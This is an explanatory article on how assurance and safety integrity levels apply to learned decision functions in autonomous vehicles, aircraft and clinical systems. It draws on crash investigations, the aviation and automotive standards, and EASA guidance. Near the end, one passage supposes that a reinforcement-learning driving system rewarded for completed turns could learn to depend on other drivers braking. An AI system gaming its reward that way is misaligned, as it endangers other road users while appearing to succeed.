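# Assurance levels for decisions made by autonomous systems: how justified confidence is defined when a learned decision function may not be valid

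## Decisions a machine makes on its own, and what it means to assure them

An assurance level sets how strong the evidence about a system must be, and how rigorous its development, before people rely on it. Engineers usually choose the level according to how bad a failure could be. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out that systems such as aircraft, cars and factory robots traditionally worked under human control or supervision. In an autonomous vehicle, aircraft or robot, software chooses the actions without that control or supervision, and developers often produce the software by fitting it to data. It is much less clear how much confidence these choices deserve, or what evidence could justify it.

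The *Body of Knowledge definitions* from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York describe autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control. Read literally, this covers a great deal, since every program makes a decision when it takes one branch over another, and the Centre concedes that the boundary is not sharp. A kettle that switches itself off at the boil counts as automatic rather than autonomous. "Autonomous" fits better where the environment is open, the range of options is very large, and the situation or the best response is considerably uncertain. City traffic easily meets these conditions. The trains of London's Docklands Light Railway, which McDermid and colleagues give as an early autonomous system, run in a far more controlled setting, where physical controls restrict access to the tracks and a signalling system governs movement.

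A system's decision function chooses an action based on what the system has sensed and inferred. Decision-making is local when the system does this on the spot, from information it has collected itself. A function is learned when developers fit its behaviour to data by machine learning instead of writing it out as rules.

European law already has a category for the kind of decision at issue. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles on predefined routes and areas, separated "operational" functions, such as steering corrections that take milliseconds, from "tactical" functions that take seconds. It listed gap acceptance, the judgement that a space in traffic is large enough to enter, as a tactical function. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced that wording, and tactical functions now include deciding when to start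 a manoeuvre. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force because the United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July and gave the countries concerned six months to object.

### A shuttle waiting to turn

In this invented example, a driverless shuttle is waiting at a junction to turn across a lane of oncoming traffic. A learned function decides whether to go or wait. The turn takes 5 seconds. The gap is the time left before the next oncoming vehicle reaches the point where the two paths cross, and a turn is unsafe if the shuttle begins it with a gap shorter than the turn needs. A turn can be unsafe even if nobody is hurt, since the oncoming driver may brake in time. The failure target, the highest rate of dangerous failure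 that the safety claim allows, is one unsafe turn in a million.

The shuttle has to choose from partial information. Its sensors measure, with some error, the position and speed of the vehicles they can detect, but they cannot detect a motorcycle hidden behind a van or measure what an approaching driver intends. Some of the resulting uncertainty is aleatory, which means that it comes from real variation in the world and more knowledge would not remove it. For example, drivers who approach from the same distance at the same speed do not all arrive at the same moment. The rest is epistemic, which means that it comes from lack of knowledge and more evidence could reduce it. For example, the developers may have few recordings of this junction with a low sun behind the traffic, and so be unsure how the decision function behaves in those conditions.

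The border between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Whether a particular driver will speed up appears random from the shuttle's observations, but a passenger in that driver's car may know. The distinction still matters in practice because another year of recorded traffic can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but only lets us measure aleatory uncertainty more exactly.

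Developers limit the situations the function must handle by stating the conditions in which they intend the system to work, called its operational design domain. In the 2022 regulation, these conditions include restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The vehicle does not always enforce these limits itself. When Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested automated cars in Arizona in 2018, it confined them to routes it had already mapped, speeds of at most 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated a fatal crash there, the software prevented anyone from engaging it off the mapped routes, but the operator in the car had to enforce the weather limit.

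### How an error travels from sensing to action

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The system uses sensors to measure properties of its surroundings, then computes more abstract properties from them, such as altitude from a barometer reading. Together, these properties form a world model, which the system uses to decide what to do. Its action changes the surroundings, which it then senses again. For road traffic, it helps to divide understanding into perception, which establishes what is there and how it is moving, and prediction, which estimates where it will be in the next few seconds.

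Suppose the shuttle's perception system places an oncoming car farther away than it is. The prediction system then estimates that the car will arrive later than it will, the decision function classifies the gap as adequate, and the shuttle pulls out. Everything downstream of perception worked correctly on the input it received. A test of the decision function alone, with accurate distances as input, would not reveal the error.

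On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car driving itself on a mapped route struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road at night. Radar detected her in good time, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system classified her as a vehicle. The label then switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object, and became bicycle at 2.6 seconds. The NTSB found that whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history to predict its path. The software therefore treated her as stationary or, once a label had held for a moment, as traffic moving along the neighbouring lane. No prediction put her even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, so the earlier predictions gave no reason to brake. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

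The last second went wrong for a different reason. The world model was now good enough, since 1.2 seconds before the collision it predicted that she would be squarely in front of the car, but the software held back its braking for a full second. Uber had built in that delay because it was concerned about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to step in. The operator, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, was looking down until about a second before the collision. McDermid and colleagues want analysts to search for errors in the world model that could lead to hazardous decisions, and separately for decisions like this one, which would be undesirable even with a perfect world model.

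A crash in San Francisco in June 2022 is closer to the shuttle's problem. A driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was turning left across traffic while another car approached at about 40 mph in a bus and right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise vehicle's path, and braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise vehicle's rear right side. The crash injured two people, and Cruise recalled the software in 80 vehicles (Shepardson, 2022, *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*).

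Cruise maintains that its vehicle chose the lesser of two risks, which may well be true given the prediction. The police report also found the other driver most at fault. Neither point establishes whether the decision was valid, meaning that people could rely on the decision function's output in that situation. The output depended on a prediction that did not hold. Cruise added that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless turns of this kind. That figure covers only one type of crash, and nobody can tell from it how many turns began with too short a gap. Until new software was ready, Cruise disabled these turns across its fleet and shrank the area of operation, in effect narrowing the operational design domain.

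### Why checking code against requirements falls short

Uber's braking delay and its handling of tracking history were design choices that an engineer could find, object to and change. After the crash, Uber revised both its path prediction and its emergency braking. Much of conventional assurance depends on engineers being able to find and change such choices before a crash.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property", such as safety. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems* (2021), from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, describes the work as gathering evidence, often from different parties, and structuring it in a logical argument. Assurance differs from capability. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on robots that carry out instructed tasks, observes that a high success rate does not establish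 that the robot complied with every constraint on a particular occasion. For example, a shuttle may finish nearly all its trips on time but begin some turns with too little room, and a count of completed trips would not show this.

If a programmer had written the shuttle's choice by hand, the code might estimate when the oncoming vehicle will arrive, compare that with the time the turn needs, and wait if there is too little. The code would implement a written requirement. Reviewers could trace that requirement to the line that implements it, and trace each line back to the requirement that justifies it, which is how they catch code that nobody asked for. Testers could test both outcomes and measure how much of the code their tests had reached. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, works roughly this way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning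 Certification* that such standards assume behaviour that engineers have specified explicitly, can trace, and can verify with deterministic tests.

With a learned function, the difficulty starts before there is anything to trace, because nobody writes down most of the intended behaviour. The shuttle's top-level requirement, not to begin a turn when the gap is too small, is easy to state. It is harder to specify how to get from a camera image to a gap. No engineer can list the pixel patterns that amount to an oncoming cyclist at dusk, and *RBT4DNN* (2025), a paper on requirements-based testing of neural networks, identifies image input as an obstacle to formal requirements for learned components. The goals are also incomplete. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a drive from York to London, on which a human driver fills in the necessary details along the way. An autonomous vehicle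 has to settle those details itself.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the missing requirements can be found in regulations, safety cases, operating procedures, incident reports and people's implicit expectations. It proposes that large general-purpose AI models draft candidate requirements, which consistency checks, test evidence and human reviewers would then gradually confirm. The proposal is still a research agenda, and even a well-drafted requirement would not show whether the trained function meets it.

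Reviewers also cannot easily trace the finished function back to whatever requirements exist. Training produces a large set of numbers, the network's weights, and no single weight corresponds to "yield to oncoming traffic". According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. The same paper also argues that neural networks fail the assumption of deterministic behaviour, on which DO-178C's tracing depends. That seems too strong, because a function whose weights stay fixed after training will ordinarily return the same output for the same input. Bezzecchi and colleagues more carefully say that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but that the logic behind them comes from correlations in the training data and not from requirements that people wrote. Repeating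 a test on the shuttle's function should therefore give the same answer, but it gives much less information about how the function will treat a slightly different scene.

Coverage measurements also lose most of their meaning. In hand-written code, a branch that never ran points to a case the tests missed. In a neural network, every neuron helps process every input, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Testing the shuttle on an empty road one clear afternoon would therefore count as full coverage of its network. Working methods conflict too. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which concerns the certification of neural networks for aircraft, contrasts the repeated, data-driven cycles of machine learning with aviation standards that expect documents phase by phase.

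The older methods are still useful. The industry studies that Bezzecchi and colleagues cite concluded only that traditional development assurance is insufficient on its own, and McDermid and colleagues hold that established principles, such as eliminating single points of failure, still apply. Conventional checks still suit the shuttle's brakes and much of the ordinary code that runs the network on its computer, but they provide little evidence about the learned behaviour.

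### The question as posed in 2020

In *Assurance levels for decision making in autonomous intelligent systems and their safety*, Fourastier, Baron and colleagues (2020) consider systems that decide locally, using the information they have collected. They acknowledge that the techniques for doing so are of limited maturity. They therefore argue that the validity and scope of a decision function's results must be weighed against "underlying assumptions, unavoidable uncertainty and hypothetical safety limitation".

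A "go" from the shuttle's learned function depends on assumptions, such as today's traffic resembling the traffic in the training data. Even if those assumptions hold, uncertainty remains because oncoming drivers vary. A "hypothetical safety limitation" could plausibly mean a limit that nobody has shown to exist but nobody can rule out, such as a type of vehicle whose speed the function consistently misjudges. Scope presumably means the conditions to which a result applies. A "go" that is sound for this gap at this junction in daylight may not be sound at the same junction after dark.

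Fourastier and colleagues also distinguish the dependability of the techniques from the assurance level of the system's own decision. A developer might train the shuttle's function carefully and see it score well in tests, yet have little reason to trust its output at a junction unlike any in the data. Engineers normally fix an assurance level during design and attach it to a component, but the validity of a decision can change from one second to the next as the traffic does. The failure target of one unsafe turn in a million has a similar limitation, because it describes the rate over many turns, while the shuttle has to decide about a single turn. Fourastier and colleagues propose to address this partly by building a trustworthiness module into the vehicle or robot.

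## How assurance levels are set, and how standards apply them to learned functions

Engineers set an assurance level by working out what could go wrong and how severe the consequences could be. They then gather the evidence that level requires. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and aviation uses ARP4754 for whole systems and DO-178C for software. The standards committees and regulators are still deciding what the same levels should require of a learned function.

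### From a hazard to a level

The technical report *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) repeats the basic terms of IEC 61508. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers assess each risk and reduce it until it is tolerable, preferably by designing out the hazard. Where they cannot, they add safety functions, which bring the equipment to a safe state or keep it there. For example, a relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Each electronic safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove.

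Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel would exceed its limit about once in ten years without protection, and the operator will tolerate this once in 20,000 years. The safety function may then fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, so it must meet SIL 3.

| Level | Probability of failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
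| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The industrial electronics makers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs publish these bands for their customers. The per-demand figures apply to functions needed at most once a year, and the hourly figures apply to functions needed more often. A SIL 3 function in constant use must fail dangerously less often than once in 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years.

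Choosing the wrong column can mislead badly. The shuttle in the illustration turns across traffic many times a day, so the hourly column applies. If it makes five such turns an hour, the target of one unsafe turn in a million is five dangerous failures in a million hours, which is SIL 1. Read as a probability per demand, the same target would be ten times stricter than the strictest value in the SIL 4 band.

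In aviation, the assurance level depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, consider how each could fail, and classify the consequences. They then assign a design assurance level to each function and to the hardware and software items that carry it out.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
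|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller margins or more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | none | 0 |

The probabilities come from European guidance for large aeroplanes, and each applies to the failure condition, whatever its cause. The objectives apply only to the software and include reviews, tests, and measurements of how much of the code the tests execute. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds two objectives to level B's 69, including a finer measure of coverage, and requires people other than the developers to check many more of the objectives.

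ISO 26262 sets an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from three judgements. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries likely to kill. Exposure runs from E1 to E4, according to how often vehicles meet the situation in which the failure would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1 to C3, according to how hard it would be for those involved to avoid the harm. Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table. A total of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

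In the shuttle example, a side-on collision with a motorcycle could easily kill, so severity is S3. The shuttle turns across traffic on most trips, so exposure is E4. Nobody on board can take over, and only the oncoming driver can prevent the crash. The level can therefore depend on a single estimate of how other drivers behave. If fewer than 90% would prevent the crash, controllability is C3 and the level is ASIL D. If analysts could show that between 90% and 99% would brake or swerve in time, the level would drop to ASIL C.

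Aviation and the car industry letter their assurance levels in opposite orders, so Level D is the second lowest in aviation, while ASIL D is the highest for cars.

### Whether rigour implies a failure rate

A level can set a failure target, a degree of rigour in development, or both. IEC 61508 sets both for each SIL because it deals with two kinds of failure. Hardware fails at random as parts wear out, and an engineer who knows how often a relay sticks can calculate how often the safety function will fail. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, which means they follow deterministically from a cause, such as a coding error, and recur whenever the same input arrives until somebody changes the design.

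Engineers cannot calculate a rate for errors they do not know about, so they follow methods of specification, review and testing that become more demanding with each level. IEC 61508 grades the result as systematic capability. ABB, which supplies safety systems, tells its customers that showing a SIL takes far more than a calculation against the target failure figure, because they must also account for systematic capability and limits on the system's architecture. According to IEC (2026), the third edition of the standard clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability achieved. Users had presumably confused the two.

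The other industries make a similar division. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, fewer than one failure per 100 million hours at ASIL D, but none for software errors. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate.

Level A software has no assigned failure rate, so it is not clear what justifies installing it where a catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so testing one system cannot show that it meets this requirement. In practice, safety analysts usually give software errors no probability. They add up the probabilities of hardware failures and leave out software errors, treating the rigour of the software's development as sufficient justification.

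The objection is correct, but it does not show that the levels are arbitrary. Two programs developed to level A can contain different numbers of errors, and the harm depends on how often real flights trigger them. Nobody has a reliable way to convert 71 completed objectives into a probability. However, more thorough reviews and tests find more errors, and assigning levels directs that effort to the software whose failure would hurt the most people. Decades of airline flying also suggest that the approach works well for conventional software, even if nobody can say exactly how much each objective contributes.

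Learned functions have no comparable record, and some of the methods are of little use for them. The coverage measurements that separate levels A, B and C, for instance, provide almost no information about a neural network. The argument that these methods have worked before is much weaker when the methods have changed.

Rigorous development and a low failure rate are also more loosely linked in learned functions than in conventional software. Developers usually measure how often a trained network gets the answer wrong, and this rate can be high even when they have done everything properly. Suppose the function in the shuttle illustration accepts an inadequate gap in one of every thousand test turns. It misses the failure target by a factor of a thousand, even though there may be no mistake in the data, the training or the code. Conversely, a low measured rate is weak evidence of safety if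 the test data omitted motorcycles, and only scrutiny of how the developers collected the data would reveal that omission.

### Why levels of autonomy are a separate scale

People often use "level" for how independently a system acts, which is a different quantity. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses four AI levels, which EASA (2026) defines by the relationship between the system and its human user:

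- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information automatically, without interacting directly with the end user or feeding into a decision.
- Level 1 systems assist people in gathering information, analysing it or deciding.
- Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically, in cooperation with people who oversee them.
- Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

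None of these levels specifies how bad a failure would be. A system that recommends a more economical altitude could be Level 1, and so could one that tells pilots in thick cloud how far away the runway is. An error by the first wastes fuel, while an error by the second could kill everyone on board.

*Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical system whose autonomy changes while almost everything else stays the same. The system, called the AI Clinician, is designed for treating sepsis, in which a severe infection causes organs to fail. It learned a strategy for dosing intravenous fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. The paper's five-level scale starts at 0, with no AI. At level 1, clinicians see the recommended dose and may ignore it. At level 2, the system changes the dose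 while a doctor continually checks. At level 3, nobody watches continuously, but the system can call for help when it is highly uncertain. At level 4, no human backup is available.

More autonomy tends to raise the assurance required because people have fewer chances to stop an error. For an equally ill patient, the same wrong dose does the same damage at every level of autonomy, but a doctor who reviews each recommendation catches some errors before they reach the patient. When a hospital removes that check, more errors get through, so the system must make fewer of them to keep the risk the same. The automotive scheme accounts for this effect through controllability, since a vehicle with no driver has one fewer person who could prevent a crash.

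Autonomy can also add new kinds of requirements. Festor and colleagues point out that a level 3 system must detect the states in which its own output may be inappropriate. A level 1 advisory system does not need that ability, provided that the clinicians actually exercise their own judgement.

It is easy to overestimate how well that condition is met. Festor and colleagues treat requirements at level 1 as quite low because a malfunction should have little effect on the final decision. EASA is more cautious, warning that operators may trust a system too much or too little and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The Uber crash, in which the operator was inattentive, supports this warning. A human check should reduce the required assurance only to the extent that it works in practice.

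EASA wants assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. Under its approach to AI tools used by aviation organisations, a tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without verifying it, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Reliance seems a better guide than autonomy, because a system whose advice nobody can realistically check has much the same power as one that acts.

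A high level of autonomy does not settle the assurance level either. Festor and colleagues compare an AI that mows a lawn badly with one that fails to keep a car in its lane on a motorway. Both may act alone, but only the driving AI needs strong evidence. They add that people can assess a system's autonomy only in relation to its task and environment. In 2021 they considered level 4 unrealistic for both cars and drug dosing. Driverless cars have since entered service, but their operators generally keep remote staff on call. It is therefore debatable whether the cars operate without human backup.

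They also assign the final decision and the burden of responsibility to the AI at levels 3 and 4. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes the opposite position. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that one principle in the FAA's 2024 AI roadmap is to avoid treating AI as a person, and that accountability must rest with the designers and developers. The FAA's position suits assurance better because an assurance level places obligations on people, and a dosing algorithm cannot carry out a review or be held accountable for skipping one.

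### Learning assurance and the W-shaped lifecycle

EASA's main adaptation for learned functions is learning assurance, which its 2024 Concept Paper sets out alongside objectives for Level 1 and Level 2 applications. Learning assurance is planned and systematic work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The trained component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs that were not in its training data, and remain robust.

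Engineers traditionally draw development as a V. The left arm runs from the requirements on the whole system down to the design and code of each part, and the right arm runs back up through tests of the parts to tests of the whole. EASA adds a second V for data management, training and validation of the model, which makes the diagram a W. Developers start with requirements for the learned component and work out what data it needs. They collect that data, check its labels and look for gaps, then train the model and test it on independent data. They must then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour, and test it as part of the full system.

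The conversion needs this attention because developers usually train a model on powerful machines that are never installed on an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that checking individual items cannot establish that the installed model still matches the trained one, so engineers have to assess this after integration. In the shuttle illustration, engineers might compress the network so that it runs fast enough on the vehicle's computer. If that made it slightly more likely to accept gaps of 4.8 seconds for a turn that takes 5, all the test results for the original network would no longer apply to the installed one.

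EASA's objectives cover much of this chain. Developers must define data quality requirements and check the data against them. They must document each version of the model well enough to trace it back through training to the raw data. If they want to claim that the training itself reliably produces a safe model, they must also qualify the training tools. EASA also calls for quantified bounds on how far performance may fall on new inputs. If the developer changes the onboard hardware or software, an analysis must establish which objectives need new evidence.

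For the shuttle, the requirement not to begin a turn when the gap is too short would become a requirement on the data: the developers would need many recordings of gaps close to 5 seconds, including some of motorcycles and some with a low sun behind the traffic. A reviewer can check whether these recordings exist and are labelled correctly. This restores part of the tracing that learned functions lose, but it connects requirements to the data, not to the behaviour of the finished network.

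EASA will initially accept only applications in which the machine-learning component contains no items at level A or B, the levels for the most critical functions, and only models that developers train on labelled examples before deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the restriction to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. A learned component must also meet the full rigour of its assigned level, even if it is a small part of a larger system. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as calling such boundaries deliberate.

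If the shuttle were an aircraft, an unsafe turn would probably be classified as hazardous or worse. Its learned decision function would then be level B or higher, which EASA would not currently accept. The restriction therefore excludes many of the decisions that make a system autonomous, unless other parts of the design limit what the learned function can do.

### A joint standard, and what the FAA dislikes about it

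Aircraft cross borders, so manufacturers want one standard that both American and European regulators accept, as they accept DO-178C. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has worked on AI since 2019 and is writing such a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It also uses learning assurance and a W-shaped lifecycle, but its first V covers the design, training and verification of the model, and its second covers the model's implementation and integration into conventional systems.

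SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) applies only to functions at assurance levels C and D, which developers assign through the usual assessment of how each function could fail. Within those levels, the severity of a failure determines which objectives developers must meet and what evidence they must produce. The draft covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models trained on labelled examples before deployment.

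Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and left the committee with about 1,800 comments to resolve. At that time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The regulators and companies on the committee have not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

The FAA has a more basic concern, which is that the draft concentrates on the development process at the expense of evaluating the deployed model. It wants applicants to write requirements around measurable characteristics of the trained model and then produce evidence that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

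- how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- the expected error when it makes predictions
- a statistical measure of confidence in its output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data covers the full range of valid inputs.

This is essentially the objection that rigorous development does not imply a failure rate, applied to learned functions. It is stronger here than against DO-178C because a trained network has a natural error rate to measure and conventional software does not. It would be odd to approve a network mainly because its developers had followed a careful procedure.

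The committee gives a partial reply in its 2025 presentation, which describes the draft as performance-based, equating safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. It also describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model errs no more often than its requirement allows. The assurance then depends heavily on who sets the allowed error rate and how they measure the model against it.

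The FAA also has to examine the process, because nobody can tell from a finished network whether its data covered the full range of valid inputs. In the shuttle example, a network trained on a year of traffic and one trained on a single dry month might score identically on the same test set. The FAA's list provides better evidence about performance, while learning assurance is better for showing that the performance figures can be trusted.

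### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules, and Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function is the clearest example so far. The function suggests the best cruising altitude for an aircraft, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins classified it as level D because it only makes a recommendation and a pilot always decides whether to follow it. The FAA and Collins chose such a modest function so that they could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without exposing flights to much risk.

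Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain. The company also documented where the training data came from, how it selected the data, and how it trained the network, including the tools and settings. It supplied test results for accuracy, reliability and the function's other requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle novel questions case by case. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standards for equipment. Collins got no relief for using a neural network as one component of a larger piece of software.

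The case shows that a regulator can approve a means of compliance for a neural network under existing aviation rules. Cofer, who co-wrote the account of the case, works for Collins, but there is little reason to doubt this limited conclusion. Extending it to a function like the shuttle's is harder, and the low assurance level is only one of the reasons.

First, DO-178C requires no structural coverage and no source code review at level D. These checks are among the least useful for learned functions, so Collins lost little by being unable to rely on them. A developer at level A would have to find replacements. Second, a conventional algorithm could already do the network's job, so Collins could presumably run that algorithm on the ground for any number of flights and compare its answers with the network's. The shuttle's developers have nothing similar to test against, because no algorithm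 produces the right answer for every gap in traffic. The pilot also has time to consider a new altitude, whereas a "go" from the shuttle takes effect at once.

### Rules for more autonomous aircraft

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. The first consultation ran for three months. EASA still presented the text as a proposal in its paper for a September 2026 conference.

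EASA (2026) covers Level 3 in a separate document, Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, released in June 2026. The document addresses operations in which the human user may be far away or absent. It also adds symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a strategy from the rewards it receives for its actions. The comment period closed on 12 August. A Concept Paper guides applicants and prepares for future rules, but it does not approve any Level 3 aircraft.

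Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate for decisions, but it makes evidence harder to obtain, as shown by the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. A network that recognises strokes in brain scans can learn from scans that doctors have labelled, but clinicians have no agreed best treatment for sepsis against which to score a dose. Researchers cannot ethically let the system experiment on patients, and they lack simulators realistic enough to use instead. A large volume of fluid may also improve the heart's output within minutes but raise the risk of kidney failure later, so it is hard to tell which of many decisions led to the outcome.

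Some of this also applies to driving. Traffic can be simulated far better than critically ill patients can, but a turn may end safely only because another driver braked, and a system rewarded for completed turns could learn to rely on that. ED-324 leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue of the standard. EUROCAE plans a report on what would need to change to cover it, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

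### Classes, usage levels and the road-vehicle standards

Outside aviation, TR 5469 offers a way to decide whether existing safety standards are adequate for a particular use of AI. The decision depends on what the AI does and whether there is a known way to assure it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Usage levels describe the AI's role. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI that forms part of a safety-relevant system. A1 applies when the AI can make decisions automatically, and A2 when it cannot, as with some diagnostic functions. B1 and B2 make the same distinction for AI that developers use only while building the system. Level C covers AI that lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that engineers have isolated well enough that it has no effect on that function.

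Technology classes describe whether known methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are insufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. No such methods are known for Class III. One system can contain technology from several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

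The shuttle's decision function is clearly at usage level A1. Its class is much harder to determine, and largely decides whether the developers can proceed under TR 5469. In Class II, they may proceed if they can meet an appropriate set of requirements. In Class III, TR 5469 provides no guidance for any usage level except D. But the developers can put the function in Class II only if they already have methods that would make it safe enough, and whether they have such methods is most of what they wanted to find out.

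Two experts from a German occupational safety institute criticised an earlier draft on similar grounds in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards. They objected that the classes depended only on compliance with safety standards and ignored the features of the technology, and that the usage levels took no account of the actual risk from the whole system. The published version lists features such as transparency and the complexity of the environment as highly relevant to classification, but it still defines the classes by whether suitable standards and methods exist.

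The criticism of usage levels is right but less damaging. A learned function that steers a warehouse cart at walking pace and one that turns the shuttle across traffic could both be A1, so a usage level cannot replace a SIL. Once engineers have derived the SIL from the hazard, the usage level can still help them find where in the system the AI could undermine that SIL.

TR 5469 describes methods but imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part specification, TS 22440, that will contain requirements. Part 3, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

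The delay matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 depends on the new specification. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes Class I software without conditions, but Class II only in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, it extends SILs only to the hardware that runs the software. IEC closed voting on the first part of the new edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

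ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, sets out principles by which each project can build its own argument that a vehicle's AI elements are safe. It does not use the classes or usage levels of TR 5469. It also omits detailed requirements that would guarantee a low enough risk, on the grounds that the applications are too varied and the technology is changing too quickly. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, so the ASIL still has to come from ISO 26262.

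ISO/PAS 8800 also has to connect two older standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a computer that corrupts the network's output. ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing has broken. If the shuttle's network misjudges a motorcycle's speed because its training data included too few motorcycles, ISO 21448 applies. That standard assigns no ASILs and instead requires developers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and show that the vehicle meets them. The shuttle's ASIL D would therefore impose strict requirements on the computer and the conventional code around the decision function, without specifying how often the function may accept a gap that is too short.

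## What justified confidence means and how much a level requires

The failure target in the shuttle illustration, one unsafe turn in a million, does not specify how sure anyone must be that the shuttle meets it. A developer who has watched the shuttle for an afternoon could claim the same rate as one who has studied it for three years, but the claim would deserve less trust.

### The two numbers in a safety claim

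A complete claim therefore needs a failure target, y, and a confidence, 1 − x, which is the probability that the system meets the target. The remainder, x, is the doubt. If p is the shuttle's actual rate of unsafe turns, the claim is

P(p ≤ y) = 1 − x.

With 1% doubt, the developers are 99% confident that no more than one turn in a million is unsafe.

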